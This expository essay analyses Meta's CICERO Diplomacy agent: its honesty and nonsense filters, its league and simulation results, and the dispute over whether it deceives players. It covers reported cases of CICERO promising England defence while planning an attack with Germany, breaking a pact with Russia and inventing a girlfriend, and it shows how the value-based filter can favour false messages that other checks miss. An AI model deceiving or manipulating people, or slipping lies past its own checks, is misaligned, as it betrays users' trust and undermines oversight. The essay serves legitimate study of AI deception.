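In a test game, CICERO played Austria and one of the paper's authors played Italy. CICERO asked whether Italy could move its unit in Venice to Piedmont and its unit in Apulia to Venice. Italy said it was planning to. Later CICERO wrote that it was "not a fan of the move to Venice" and asked whether Italy would hold there. Italy pointed out that CICERO had suggested the move, then said the unit in Venice would hold and offered support into the Aegean. CICERO accepted and said all was well.

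The intent-correspondence filter compares a message with CICERO's own planned orders, so it was not designed to catch this contradiction, which concerned Italy's orders and an earlier message. The published transcript leaves out the messages in between and doesn't show the intents. CICERO may have changed its plan, in which case each message could have matched the plan behind it, but Italy would still have seen a contradiction.

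CICERO used nonsense classifiers to catch mistakes of this sort. The team trained 16 of them to tell human messages from damaged or machine-written ones. For some, it swapped place names, so that a message about Paris became one about Picardy. For one, it deleted up to three earlier messages, so that a sensible reply no longer followed from the conversation. For several others, it blanked out half the words of a message and had a language model fill the gaps without access to the board or the conversation. Some classifiers specialised in numbers, negations or the reasons people give for their moves, which the message model often got wrong.

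CICERO discards a message if any of the 16 classifiers gives it a score above that classifier's threshold. Together, the classifiers detected 83% of the nonsensical messages in a set of 362 labelled by experts. In the league games they rejected 53% of messages, so CICERO had to generate about two for each one that passed this stage. The classifier trained on deleted history, which is perhaps the closest match to the Venice case, flagged only 1.2% of messages. Meta AI cites the Venice exchange as evidence that the filters are not perfect.

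Rejecting so many messages could have made CICERO dull, because short messages like "ok" rarely contain mistakes and so usually pass the filters. The team chose the thresholds partly to avoid this. On test messages, the classifiers reduced the median message length by 7.3%, but by only 1.7% among messages of at least 30 characters.

Simpler rules removed messages that repeated earlier ones verbatim, contained offensive language, or discussed things the model had no information about, such as its personal life or previous games. To catch offensive language, the team extended an existing word list with terms from Diplomacy games rather than use a general-purpose classifier, which might flag "Let's attack France". Another rule rejected any message under 20 characters if it was the first to that player in the turn or followed another short one. In a sample of 1,330 unfiltered messages, the simpler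 rules rejected 15.5%, most of them under the short-message rule.

### When honesty costs points

The announcement about Holland is truthful, grammatical and consistent with the plan, so it could pass all the filters described so far. The *value-based filter* estimates what such a message would cost:

1. The message model writes eight candidates.
2. For each candidate, the program adds the message to the history and recomputes the anchor policies for CICERO and the recipient.
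3. It runs piKL again for the two players to predict the recipient's orders.
4. It calculates CICERO's expected score if it plays its intended action against those orders.

The prediction for Germany can't adapt to the action CICERO has chosen, because Germany doesn't know which action that is. In the calculation, an attack is therefore still a surprise unless the dialogue suggests it is coming.

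If the highest and lowest of the eight scores differ by at least 0.007, or by a factor of at least 1.1, CICERO discards the three lowest-scoring messages and picks at random from the other five. Otherwise it keeps all eight. A difference of 0.007 is about a twentieth of an average player's share of the score. When a player's expected score is below 0.07, a factor of 1.1 is a smaller gap than 0.007, so the filter responds to smaller differences when CICERO is weak.

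The team set the thresholds so that the filter would apply about 15% of the time. When it applies, it discards three candidates in eight, which removes about 6% of candidates overall. The team chose to remove only the lowest-scoring messages, rather than always send the highest-scoring one, to avoid restricting the dialogue too much.

Diplomacy experts then compared rejected messages with accepted ones in 127 situations. When they had a preference, they chose the accepted message 62% of the time and the rejected one 38% of the time. Even if they had a preference in all 127 situations, sampling error would put the true rate for accepted messages between about 54% and 70%, so the filter did better than chance.

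### Why messages count only through the anchor

A more direct method would be to train a network to predict a player's final score from the board and a message. But the network could give high scores to messages that result from winning rather than help cause it. If winning players write more confidently, for example, it could learn to rate confident messages highly, even though confidence may not improve a losing position.

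In CICERO's filter, a message affects the estimate only through the anchor policies, which predict what people would do after such a conversation. piKL uses these policies to predict the recipient's orders, and the value model scores the resulting boards without taking the dialogue as input. A boast that doesn't change Germany's predicted orders therefore doesn't raise its own score.

The anchor can wrongly predict a move because a message implies that a player agreed to it, as the imitation policy did with Russia's false thanks to England. CICERO's own candidate messages could cause the same error. If CICERO considered thanking France for agreeing to leave Paris when France had agreed to nothing, the anchor might predict that France would leave, making the message seem very valuable. piKL lowers the predicted probability of that move because leaving Paris would be bad for France. Bakhtin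 and colleagues claim only that the method "partially mitigates" the problem.

The estimate covers only the recipient's reaction. If CICERO tells France about the attack on Holland, France might warn Germany, but the calculation takes Germany's orders from the self-play policy, which receives no messages. The disclosure therefore looks harmless unless it changes what France does.

### Eight messages to Germany

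The following example, with invented numbers, applies both filters to the same candidate messages. England's planned orders start with a probability of 10%, and England expects a score of 0.20 if Germany leaves Holland undefended and 0.16 if Germany defends it.

| Message to Germany | Change in probability of England's planned orders | Chance that Germany defends Holland | England's expected score | Rejected by |
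|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announces the move to Holland | +60 points | 95% | 0.162 | Value-based filter |
| Threatens Germany without naming a target | +10 points | 75% | 0.170 | Value-based filter |
| Complains about the German fleet in Denmark | +3 points | 60% | 0.176 | Value-based filter |
| Asks about Germany's plans for Russia | 0 | 40% | 0.184 | Neither |
| Remarks on Italy's poor start | 0 | 40% | 0.184 | Neither |
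| Suggests that Germany attack Warsaw | 0 | 30% | 0.188 | Neither |
| Promises to keep the fleet in the North Sea | −8 points | 15% | 0.194 | Intent-correspondence filter |
| Offers to support Germany in Holland | −9 points | 10% | 0.196 | Intent-correspondence filter |

The value-based filter gives its best scores to the two false messages because they make Germany less likely to defend. The intent-correspondence filter gives its best score to the announcement. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, the value-based filter favours messages that influence the partner's policy to CICERO's benefit, while the intent-correspondence filter favours messages that reinforce the partner's belief that CICERO will do what it intends.

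These aims are usually compatible when CICERO is messaging an ally. If England wants German support for a convoy to Belgium, announcing the convoy makes England's plan more believable and German support more likely. The aims conflict when CICERO plans to attack the recipient, because it then benefits if the recipient misunderstands its plan.

The example still contains a question, a remark about Italy and a suggestion, none of which misstates England's orders. But the suggestion about Warsaw helps the attack, because it may draw German attention away from Holland. In the Stanford CS25 lecture, Brown says the aim in such situations was for CICERO to send nothing or something much blander, "not an outright lie necessarily". In Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world*, he says the team filtered out the most extreme forms of deception but that the bot will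 sometimes "strategically leave out information", such as parts of a plan to attack the player it is writing to. Critics and defenders of CICERO can disagree about whether such omissions are deceptive, but CICERO can make them without a component that decides what to hide. The message model writes varied candidates, and the filters remove those that reveal too much or deny the plan.

The team always based CICERO's messages on its true plan, though in principle they could have let it lie whenever a lie had the highest expected score. Brown's reason is that the best players lie rarely because they weigh the gain against the loss of trust, and CICERO couldn't make this comparison because its value model doesn't take dialogue as input. In the table, the false offer of support scores 0.012 higher than the question about Russia, but that figure leaves out what Germany might do in later years after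 discovering the lie. The intent-correspondence filter compensates for this only crudely, because it applies the same threshold whether a lie would gain 0.001 or 0.1.

Neither filter reliably blocks these messages. The value-based filter compares the candidate messages only with one another, not with the option of sending nothing. If all eight announced the attack, their scores would be similar and the filter would keep them all. If four announced it and the other four were harmless, the filter would remove three of the announcements, and CICERO would have a one-in-five chance of picking the fourth unless another filter caught it.

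The intent-correspondence filter can miss lies about an attack that already seemed very unlikely. If the model gave England's planned orders a probability of only 0.4% before the message, no promise could lower it by 0.5 percentage points, so the filter could not reject either of the false messages in the table. Such low probabilities may be common late in the game, when a player has many units and the probability is spread over many combinations of orders. In this example, the two false messages would pass both filters and have the highest expected scores of the eight. CICERO's main protection against sending them would be that the message model usually follows its intent.

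## Whether talking changed play: league games, simulations and a later study

CICERO's messages could match its plans without helping it. Whether they helped depends on what players ordered after a conversation and how the games ended. Evidence on both comes from the 2022 league, simulated games between programs, and later games in which people knew they might be talking to a program.

### The 2022 league

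Bakhtin and colleagues entered CICERO in 40 blitz games of an online league on webDiplomacy between 19 August and 13 October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. CICERO faced six people in every game and 82 different people overall. The team did not tell them during the games that one player was a program, because it expected people would try to identify the program and treat it differently. No message sent during a game showed suspicion, but one player wondered in a chat after a game whether one of CICERO's accounts was a bot.

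CICERO's mean score was 25.8%. The seven scores in a game add up to 100%, so its six human opponents averaged 12.4%. CICERO scored about 1.8 times the equal share of 14.3%.

CICERO's scores varied widely from game to game in the team's simulations, where the error margins imply a standard deviation of about 28 percentage points. If the league games varied as much, the standard error over 40 games would be about 4.5 points. CICERO's score would then be two and a half standard errors above an equal share, which is unlikely to be luck, although its true average could be below 20% or above 30%.

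Nine people had a higher average than CICERO, but six of them played only one game, and a player can take nearly half the points in a single good game. Among the 46 participants who played more than one game, CICERO came fourth, in the top 10%. Among the 19 who played at least five, it came second, behind someone who averaged 35.1% over 11 games. CICERO also won an eight-game tournament within the league. The tournament ranked its 21 participants by the average of their best three games, which favours frequent players, and only six participants played five or more games.

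### Why the score is not evidence about dialogue

A program can match CICERO's 25.8% score against people without sending messages. CICERO's forerunner Diplodocus scored 26% and 27% in its no-press tournament, where nobody could talk. The comparison is loose because the players were different and Diplodocus had no talking opponents to compete with. But it shows that planning and good forecasts can produce such a score, so CICERO's result doesn't show how much its messages helped.

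Bakhtin and colleagues calculated what CICERO would have ordered in the league games if it had skipped the conversation on each turn. They report no direct test, in which the same planner would play in the same league sometimes with messages and sometimes without, and they describe running many more tests with people as impractical.

### Supports before and after a conversation

Support orders are a useful measure of coordination because a support has to name the exact move another player makes, and players who haven't talked have to guess that move.

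The team compared CICERO's final orders with the orders CICERO had computed at the start of the same turn, before any messages. The team also computed what Diplodocus, which ignores dialogue, would have ordered in the same positions. The figures are averages per game.

| Orders | Supports given to other players | Effective supports | Supports given to other players' moves | Coordinated supports |
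|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human players | 6.921 | 1.721 | 4.800 | 3.514 |
| Diplodocus | 7.375 | 0.975 | 3.625 | 1.575 |
| CICERO, start of turn | 5.775 | 1.100 | 3.550 | 2.075 |
| CICERO, final orders | 6.875 | 1.475 | 4.075 | 2.600 |

A support is effective if the turn would have ended differently had the supporting unit held instead. It is coordinated if the move it supports took place. Both columns include supports a player received as well as those it gave, so the coordinated supports are not a fraction of the column before them.

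Over the 40 games, the conversations raised CICERO's coordinated supports from 83 to 104 and its effective supports from 44 to 59. Diplodocus gave other players the most supports, but only 63 supports to or from it would have been coordinated. Pairs of human players still had about 35% more coordinated supports per game than CICERO. The average person in these games scored less than half as much as CICERO and so probably had fewer units to coordinate.

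This is the closest the league data come to isolating the effect of dialogue, because the board, the opponents and the planner are the same before and after the conversation. But the comparison captures only how a turn's messages changed CICERO's own orders, because it uses the orders the other players submitted after talking in both cases. If CICERO already planned to enter Bohemia and persuaded Italy to support the move, Italy's support would match both CICERO's initial and final orders, and the comparison would miss the effect of the message. CICERO's orders at the start of a turn can also reflect conversations from earlier turns. For both reasons, the comparison probably understates how much talking improved coordination.

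It also doesn't show how much the coordination helped CICERO, since a support that CICERO gives may help only the ally who receives it. The conversations added about three effective supports every eight games, but the team gives no error margins for the counts and no estimate of the points gained.

### One program against six copies of another

To measure the effect on scores, Bakhtin and colleagues simulated games in which one program faced six copies of another. They ran 280 games for each pairing, with the single program playing each of the seven powers 40 times. The six opponents were either CICEROs or *imitation agents*, which took their orders and the subjects of their messages from models of human play.

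| Single program | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six CICEROs |
|---|---|---|
| CICERO | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| CICERO with a value model trained only on human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| CICERO without writing or using messages | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| CICERO without intents or filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| CICERO sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |

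A program that plays against six copies of itself must average 14.3%. The other figures have error margins of 0.5 to 1.9 points. CICERO's score of 25.8% with the weaker value model matches its league score only by coincidence.

The version that neither wrote nor used messages is the most direct test of dialogue here. Against six CICEROs, it scored about four points less than the full program. Replacing the value model cost more, about six points. Against six imitation agents, the loss of dialogue cost 21 points and the weaker value model again cost about six. (The version without dialogue also used a different anchor model, one trained without messages, so a little of its loss may have come from that change.)

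Whether an agent that talks without planning outscores one that plans without talking even depends on the opponents. The imitation agent writes fluent messages but does no planning. Against six CICEROs, it scored 4.5%, less than half of what CICERO scored there without messages. Against six imitation agents, it scored 14.3%, while CICERO without messages scored 10.8%. Applying any of these results to people requires knowing which kind of opponent people resemble.

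### What imitation agents respond to

CICERO did no worse against imitation agents when the team turned off its intents and filters. It scored 35.5% without both and 35.8% when the team turned off only the nonsense filters, slightly above its usual 32.0%, though the differences could be due to chance. Its messages almost certainly got worse without them, because the nonsense filters caught most of the nonsense in a labelled test, and experts rating messages in 126 situations had found fewer contradictions when the model used intents.

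The number of messages explains this. CICERO's filters rejected more than half of the messages it generated in the league, so a version without filters can send more. When the team plotted each program's score against the number of messages it sent, the two rose together almost perfectly. CICERO scored 50.4% when it sent about four times as many messages, and 52.0% when it did so without intents. Imitation agents are friendlier to players who write to them often, even when the messages are friendly but meaningless.

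Among human players, those who write more tend to play better. Bakhtin and colleagues found that the top 5% of rated players on webDiplomacy sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), Li, Ng and colleagues used a language model to label human messages with eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. For each tactic, players who used it more often tended to gain more supply centres that year, with correlations from 0.13 to 0.24. The use of every tactic was also strongly correlated with how much a player wrote.

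A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in gains, and part of it may arise because doing well leads players to talk more. A player in a strong position has more allies to plan with, and one who is about to lose everything has little left to discuss. When Li and colleagues compared players with equal numbers of centres, eventual winners still used the tactics more than losers did, so position alone is an unlikely explanation. But better players may write more and also make better moves, without the writing causing the gains.

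The league gives a rough check on how far people resemble imitation agents. CICERO used the same talkative settings in the league, and its score against people was about half the 50.4% it reached in the simulation. People were either harder to win over with many messages or better at choosing moves, and probably both. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that games against imitation agents may not be a reliable way to evaluate changes to dialogue. Such games can't measure what intents and filters contribute, because the opponents hardly distinguish a useful proposal from nonsense. They do show that staying silent lowers an agent's score when everyone else responds to talk, but the 21-point loss doesn't indicate how much silence would lower its score against people.

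Games against six copies of CICERO, by contrast, probably understate the harm that bad messages do. In these games, a program with intents scored almost the same as one without, and quadrupling the number of messages made little difference. Each copy relies heavily on expected scores, and its value model cannot account for lost trust. A person who receives two contradictory proposals may look for another ally for the rest of the game, but a copy of CICERO adjusts its forecast only as far as its anchor policy changes.

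### Games against people who expected a program

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran the 2022 system in 24 new games for *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. Each game had two to four people, and CICERO took the remaining seats. Across all the games, people filled 69 seats, some of them playing more than once, and CICERO filled 99. The team recruited the players on Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Games usually ended after 14 turns, with ten minutes of negotiation in each turn. Unlike the league players, these people knew in advance that programs would take part, and the team asked them to guess which of their opponents were CICERO.

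CICERO won 20 of the 24 games, but it had more than half the seats and would have won about 14 if every seat had had the same chance. The results by power are stronger evidence of its skill. CICERO finished with more centres than people did when playing each of the seven powers, by margins ranging from 0.2 centres for Italy to 6.9 for Austria. The study reproduces CICERO's strong play under different conditions, but again the result doesn't separate the effect of its planning from that of its messages.

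To study the messages separately, the team needed to know which moves players proposed or promised in them. It trained a parser to turn each message into an *abstract meaning representation* (AMR), a graph that records who does what to whom. For example, if England offered to support a German fleet from the Skagerrak into Sweden, the graph would contain the German move and England's support for it, whatever words England used.

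The team measured the parser's accuracy with SMATCH, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely the parser's graphs match graphs made by people. A general parser scored 22.8 on Diplomacy messages. Training it on Diplomacy examples raised the score to 61.9. Adding the names of the sender and recipient and spelling out pronouns and abbreviations raised it to 66.6, a level at which many graphs still contain mistakes.

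The study then compares these moves with the players' orders before and after the negotiation. People entered their planned orders at the start of each turn. For CICERO, the team used the intents that the program had logged. If *a* is a move mentioned in a message, the definitions are:

- a *broken commitment*: the sender agrees to make move *a*, but *a* is not among the sender's final orders;
- *persuasion*: the sender suggests move *a* to the recipient, *a* was not among the recipient's planned orders, and *a* is among the recipient's final orders.

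If Germany agrees to enter Sweden but attacks Norway instead, it has broken a commitment. If Germany had planned to enter the North Sea but moves to Sweden after England suggests it, England has persuaded Germany.

Wongkamjan and colleagues treat a broken commitment as one form of deception, even when a player honestly changes plans and fails to mention it. They count lies separately by asking people to mark their own false messages. CICERO cannot do this, so the study has no such count for it.

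### Broken commitments

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Rate per message | Share of persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to a person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% | 7.0% |
| Person to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 21.1% |

People broke commitments about twice as often per message as CICERO did. But CICERO wrote about 205 messages per seat and people wrote about 107, so the number of broken commitments per seat was nearly the same, at about 1.3 a game for CICERO and 1.4 for people. CICERO may have had more opportunities to break commitments, since it usually kept more units. The study doesn't report the number of broken commitments per commitment made, which would settle the comparison.

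The detector also made many mistakes. In a check of 4,792 messages, experts found 28 deceptive ones. The detector flagged 20 of these and 19 others, for a precision of 51% and a recall of 71%. Some false alarms came from short replies such as "Sure", from which the parser sometimes produced impossible moves. If people write such replies more often than CICERO does, the detector will exaggerate how often people break their word. It also cannot detect broken promises that name no moves. For example, one person playing Italy deceived a CICERO playing Turkey about an alliance, and the detector had no move to compare with the final orders.

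People marked 318 of their own messages as lies, 273 to CICERO and 45 to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these as 3.7% and 0.6% of all human messages. However, people sent more than twice as many messages to CICERO as to each other. They marked about 5.3% of their messages to CICERO as lies, and about 2.0% of their messages to other people. The team suggests that people still lied to CICERO more often because they believed it would not hold a grudge.

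People also trusted CICERO less than they trusted each other, judging 14.4% of its messages to be lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. These judgements are poor evidence of actual lying, because senders had marked only five of the 162 suspected human messages as lies. Still, a player who suspects that a message is a lie is less likely to follow its advice.

### Persuasion

About 8% of messages from people and CICERO each were attempts to persuade. CICERO succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts on people, which comes to roughly 60 changed moves over the 24 games, or two or three per game. People were almost twice as successful with each other. The detector was more reliable for persuasion, with a precision of 81% and a recall of 72%.

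Unlike the league data, these figures cover people's plans both before and after they heard from CICERO. They still don't prove that CICERO's messages caused the changes. A player may drop a plan because of someone else's message or because he thinks of a better move, and a sensible suggestion will sometimes match the new plan by chance. The measure also misses some real influence, such as when CICERO convinces an ally to keep a plan the ally was about to abandon, or earns goodwill that helps it two game years later.

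The gap between CICERO and people may reflect suspicion as well as weaker messages. These players were trying to spot programs, and by the end of a game their guesses had an average F-score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.81. In a game with three people, four of each person's six opponents are CICERO. If the score measures how well people spotted CICERO, a player who called all six opponents programs would have scored 0.80, so the guesses are weak evidence that CICERO's writing revealed it as a program. Still, players may ignore proposals from any opponent they believe is a program, whether or not they are right. CICERO may have been more persuasive in the league, where hardly anyone suspected it, but the team there did not record people's plans before negotiation.

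### Replacing the messages with random ones

Wongkamjan and colleagues also tested whether the content of CICERO's messages mattered when it played against itself. In each of 180 games, three of the seven CICEROs could send messages and four played without communication. The three used one of these kinds of message, with 60 games for each:

- ordinary CICERO messages;
- only messages from which the parser could extract game actions;
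- messages picked at random from old games, matched to the right sender, recipient and year.

The random messages look like Diplomacy talk but have nothing to do with the current position. If CICERO gained from what it said, players with meaningful messages should have finished with more centres than players with random ones. Neither of the two meaningful kinds did significantly better. Messages with game actions had the larger estimated gain, at 0.2 centres, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 centres.

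This experiment isolates the effect of message content much better than the games against imitation agents, because it replaces sensible messages with irrelevant ones while keeping the planner the same. Its result is less decisive than it looks, since it can't rule out a gain of 0.9 centres, which would be substantial when the average player holds about five. Only three players in each game could talk, so each had only two talking partners. The recipients were also all CICEROs, which respond weakly to messages in the other simulations too.

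Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that CICERO wins mainly through strategy. Their results support this for games among CICEROs, but the strongest evidence for games with people is indirect. CICERO won those games often even though it changed few people's moves. The team proposed a more direct test, in which CICERO would play people with its messages limited to game actions. If it still won as often, the rest of its conversation would have contributed little to its wins.

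### CICERO's advice to human players

The same research group later came closer to a randomised experiment with people. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) turned CICERO into an adviser called PHOLUS. In 12 games with 41 human players, PHOLUS chose at random every turn whether to give each player suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither, so that better players could not choose the more useful kind of advice.

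The team estimated how each kind of advice was related to the number of centres a player gained or lost that turn. Players did best when they received both suggested moves and suggested messages. Suggested moves alone had a slight positive effect, and having no advice had a slight negative one. Suggested messages alone were associated with worse results, which suggests that CICERO's wording was not valuable in itself.

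This may be because PHOLUS based its messages on the moves a player had already entered. A player with a poor plan would then get help promoting it, while one who also received suggested moves could first choose a better plan. But the estimated effects were small, and the experiment covered only 12 games. Players also used few of the suggested messages (6.3% for beginners and 3.4% for experienced players), although many wrote something similar in their own words. The experiment therefore tests the value of seeing CICERO's suggestions more than the effect of its messages on recipients. And because the advice changed from turn to turn, Gu and colleagues could not measure how much an ally's trust helps when it builds up over several years of play.

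## Broken promises and the dispute over deception

The public dispute over CICERO's honesty is mostly about four exchanges. CICERO appears to have betrayed a human player in three of them, and it claimed to have a girlfriend in the fourth. Its developers had presented it as largely honest, but critics took the exchanges as proof that it had learned to deceive people.

### What the developers claimed

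In *Science*, Bakhtin and colleagues note that dishonesty is common in Diplomacy and that they used planning to make CICERO's dialogue "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They acknowledge in the same discussion that CICERO occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. The article gives no figure for how often CICERO kept its word.

A stronger phrase, that CICERO would "never intentionally backstab", comes from a 2022 tweet by Mike Lewis, a co-author of the *Science* article. It appears in neither the article nor Meta AI's announcement. *AI Deception* quotes part of the tweet in its reference list, including Lewis's statement that "all its messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take". The online essay *We need to talk about Cicero* quotes the tweet's ending, "However, sometimes it changes its mind…"

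Read in full, Lewis's tweet claims only that CICERO's messages match its plan at the time of writing. CICERO could attack an ally later without contradicting the tweet, provided that its plan had changed in between. The main text of *AI Deception* quotes only the words about backstabbing and takes them to mean that CICERO would not attack its allies, which is a broader claim and easier to refute. But even the narrower claim is too strong, because Lewis says "all" messages match the plan and the *Science* article reports that some did not.

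Meta's team, posting as MetaAI_Official, made the same distinction between lying and changing plans when it answered questions on Reddit in December 2022. *AI Deception* appeared eight months later, so the team was responding to the general charge of deception, not to the paper's evidence. Vice went further than the team and wrote that CICERO's creators had intentionally removed its ability to lie, although the message model could still write a false promise by departing from its intent.

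### The four exchanges

*AI Deception* began as a critique of Meta's claims of honesty and grew into a survey of deception by AI systems. Park, Goldstein and colleagues released it in August 2023, and the journal *Patterns* published it on 10 May 2024, according to Live Science's *'Master of deception'*. The paper holds that an honest commitment must be sincere when made and must then be kept. It argues that CICERO violated both conditions and calls it "an expert liar". In a summary of the paper, they say that the developers' claims of honesty "are false".

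Park and colleagues' main example comes from game 438141, in which CICERO played France. CICERO asked Germany which of them should move into the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England there if anyone invaded. Finally, it told Germany to move in and remarked that "England thinks I'm supporting him". Park and colleagues call this *premeditated deception*. They argue that CICERO can't have changed its mind, because it had already planned the betrayal with Germany when it promised to defend England.

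In the same game, CICERO agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, an area that both players promise to keep their units out of. But it soon proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. *AI Deception* describes this as betrayal.

In the third exchange, which Haydn Belfield posted on Twitter in 2022, CICERO was playing Austria. It had a non-aggression agreement with the human playing Russia, then attacked Russia. When the player asked why, CICERO answered that it had expected Russia to "take the guaranteed gains in Turkey" and then betray Austria.

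The last exchange concerned an absence from the game rather than orders. CICERO was playing France when its computers went down for ten minutes. When a player later asked where it had been, CICERO replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Emily Dinan, a member of the development team, posted the exchange in 2022 as a joke.

*AI Deception* reports an actual attack only in the Russian case. For the North Sea and the demilitarised zone, it gives the messages but not the orders the players submitted afterwards.

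### Five kinds of mismatch

Words and orders can come apart in several ways, and the two sides often argue about different ones.

- A *false report* contradicts the orders that CICERO plans at the moment it sends the message.
- A *revised plan* makes a message untrue that matched CICERO's planned orders when it wrote.
- An *unmentioned attack* leaves the victim with a wrong impression, even if every statement to the victim is true.
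- An *unplanned promise* concerns later turns, for which CICERO has not compared possible orders by expected score.
- An *invented fact* concerns the world outside the game.

Only a false report contradicts what Lewis wrote about messages and current plans. The four exchanges can be classified as follows.

| Exchange | Likely mismatch | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Defence of the North Sea | False report or revised plan | The intent behind the promise to England |
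| Demilitarised zone | Revised plan or unplanned promise | Whether the agreement covered later turns, and whether France entered the zone |
| Non-aggression with Russia | Revised plan or unplanned promise, perhaps with an unmentioned attack | When CICERO last promised peace, and what it planned then |
| The girlfriend | Invented fact | None, since the statement is false whatever CICERO planned |

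The submitted orders can show whether CICERO broke a promise, but not whether the promise was false when CICERO made it. Determining that requires knowing the sender's plan at the time of writing. The players in *It Takes Two to Lie* recorded something similar by marking their own messages as true or false as they wrote them. CICERO's equivalent is the intent, which the program can log, as it did for the later study by Wongkamjan and colleagues. The exchanges in *AI Deception* include the messages but not the intents behind them.

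The published conversations are also incomplete. Meta's file for game 438141 shows CICERO's dialogue with England, Germany and Russia, but not with Austria, Italy or Turkey. Bakhtin and colleagues say they asked players for consent before publishing their conversations. If an Italian message led CICERO to change its plan, a reader of the file would see the new plan without the reason for it.

### How a promise goes out of date

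CICERO normally recomputes its intents after every message, so a promise to England commits it only until the next calculation, which may come seconds later. It can then break the promise for a modest gain in expected score. Planning also uses random samples, so CICERO could switch between two plans with almost equal scores without learning anything new.

Making a promise can make breaking it more attractive to CICERO. It can write a sincere promise, calculate that England will defend the North Sea less well because of the promise, and attack for that reason.

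CICERO's shortcuts in the league's five-minute turns caused further gaps between its messages and its plans. When it reused an intent, it could base a second promise on a plan that it would have dropped if it had recalculated with the first promise in the history. CICERO also used a separate machine to prepare messages for each recipient, and that machine did not start again when another player wrote to CICERO, so a message could be slightly out of date by the time CICERO sent it.

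The following invented example shows how this could happen to France.

| Time left in the turn | Event | Plan in use |
|---|---|---|
| 3:00 | The machine for England starts writing | Support England in the North Sea |
| 2:50 | Germany suggests a joint attack on the North Sea | |
| 2:45 | The machine for Germany computes a new plan | Support the German attack |
| 2:40 | England receives a promise of support | Support England in the North Sea |
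| 2:30 | Germany receives an acceptance | Support the German attack |

Germany suggested an attack, France promised to protect England, and France then joined the attack. To someone reading the messages, this looks like a plot, although each machine wrote from the plan it had. Whether the promise to England misreported CICERO's plan depends on which plan counts as CICERO's at 2:40. The promise matched the plan of the machine that wrote it, but CICERO as a whole had already computed another.

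A human player who changed plans at 2:45 could write to England again to withdraw the promise. CICERO could too, but changing its plan did not itself prompt a correction, because the scheduling model did not take the intent as input. If CICERO last calculated its intent just before the deadline, it had no time to tell anyone.

### Did CICERO plan to betray England?

The order of the North Sea messages is the critics' best evidence. CICERO's opening question to Germany suggests that its plan already included an attack on the North Sea, although the message model sometimes added ideas that were not in the intent. If the plan did include the attack at that point, there are four possible explanations for the promise to England.

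The message model may have written a promise that contradicted a hostile plan, and the intent-correspondence filter may have failed to catch it. The promise would then have misstated CICERO's plan, and Lewis's claim would be wrong about this message.

CICERO may instead have changed its plan twice, first to defend England and then back to attacking. The order of the messages doesn't exclude this. Park and colleagues rule out a change of mind because the talk with Germany came first, but CICERO did not treat an earlier agreement as settled. *We need to talk about Cicero* grants that this reading is technically possible but calls it an absurd way to think about deception. It is less absurd as an account of how the program worked, because CICERO often recomputed its plan and a promise could itself make an attack more attractive. But the reading requires two changes in a short time, and the promise's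 effect would readily explain only the return to attacking.

A third possibility is that the machine writing CICERO's messages to England was working from an outdated plan. Timestamps would help check this. If CICERO wrote to England only seconds after making an agreement with Germany, the plan could have been out of date, but this would be unlikely after a gap of several minutes.

The promise was also conditional, since CICERO offered to defend England if anyone invaded. Players submit their orders simultaneously, so France had to order the support in advance to keep the promise that turn. If CICERO meant a later invasion, it was promising support it had not planned.

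The word "premeditated" is hard to defend under any of these explanations. A player who premeditates a betrayal chooses the promise as a step towards the attack. CICERO's planner compared orders for the current turn, and an intent could not include an instruction to reassure England first. The value-based filter could favour a false reassurance over other candidates, but only after the message model had written it. Even a false report would therefore more likely be a writing error that passed the filters than part of a scheme.

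The remark that England thought France was supporting him is good evidence that CICERO's plan was hostile by then, but weak evidence about the plan behind the earlier promise. A person who wrote it would almost certainly know that the promise was false and expect to profit from it. But CICERO's intents contain orders, not beliefs, so the message model produced the remark from what it had learned of human conversation and from the history.

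Later accounts leave out these uncertainties. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, cites *AI Deception* and says that CICERO engaged in premeditated deception by planning fake alliances. *AI Deception* says that CICERO's repeated deception helped it win game 438141, where it finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. But a single game can't show how CICERO would have done if it had kept its promises.

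### Peace agreements and excuses

The agreements with England and Russia seem to have covered several turns, while CICERO's intents never extended beyond the next turn in which units move. When CICERO agreed to a lasting peace, the message might be consistent with its current orders, but CICERO had no plan to stay peaceful for several years, so calling such a case a "revised plan" is too generous.

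*We need to talk about Cicero* repeats a defence of such messages by a commenter on the forum LessWrong. The commenter argued that when CICERO promises to keep Galicia demilitarised, it may not be committing itself to keeping troops out, but only using a phrase that winning players use in such positions. A language model can learn the phrase that way. But CICERO's messages were meant to express its planned orders, and the other player had good reason to read the promise as a commitment.

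The Russian case also depends on when CICERO made the promise and when it attacked. If CICERO promised peace on the turn of the attack, it either misstated its plan or changed the plan within minutes. If the promise was several turns old and CICERO wrote about something else before attacking, it also failed to mention the attack. If the attack came near the end of a league game, a strong human player might have done the same. *On the Diplomacy AI*, an essay about the league, argues that the fixed end in 1908 makes it right to betray the leading players, and that people are slow to adapt to this.

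CICERO's answer to Russia is a separate claim about why CICERO attacked. Intents contain no reasons, so the message model must have produced this reason by imitating what people write after a betrayal. The reason may still have been accurate, because CICERO forecast Russia's orders before attacking and may have given a high probability to a Russian attack on Austria. Nobody can tell whether the explanation was true without seeing that forecast.

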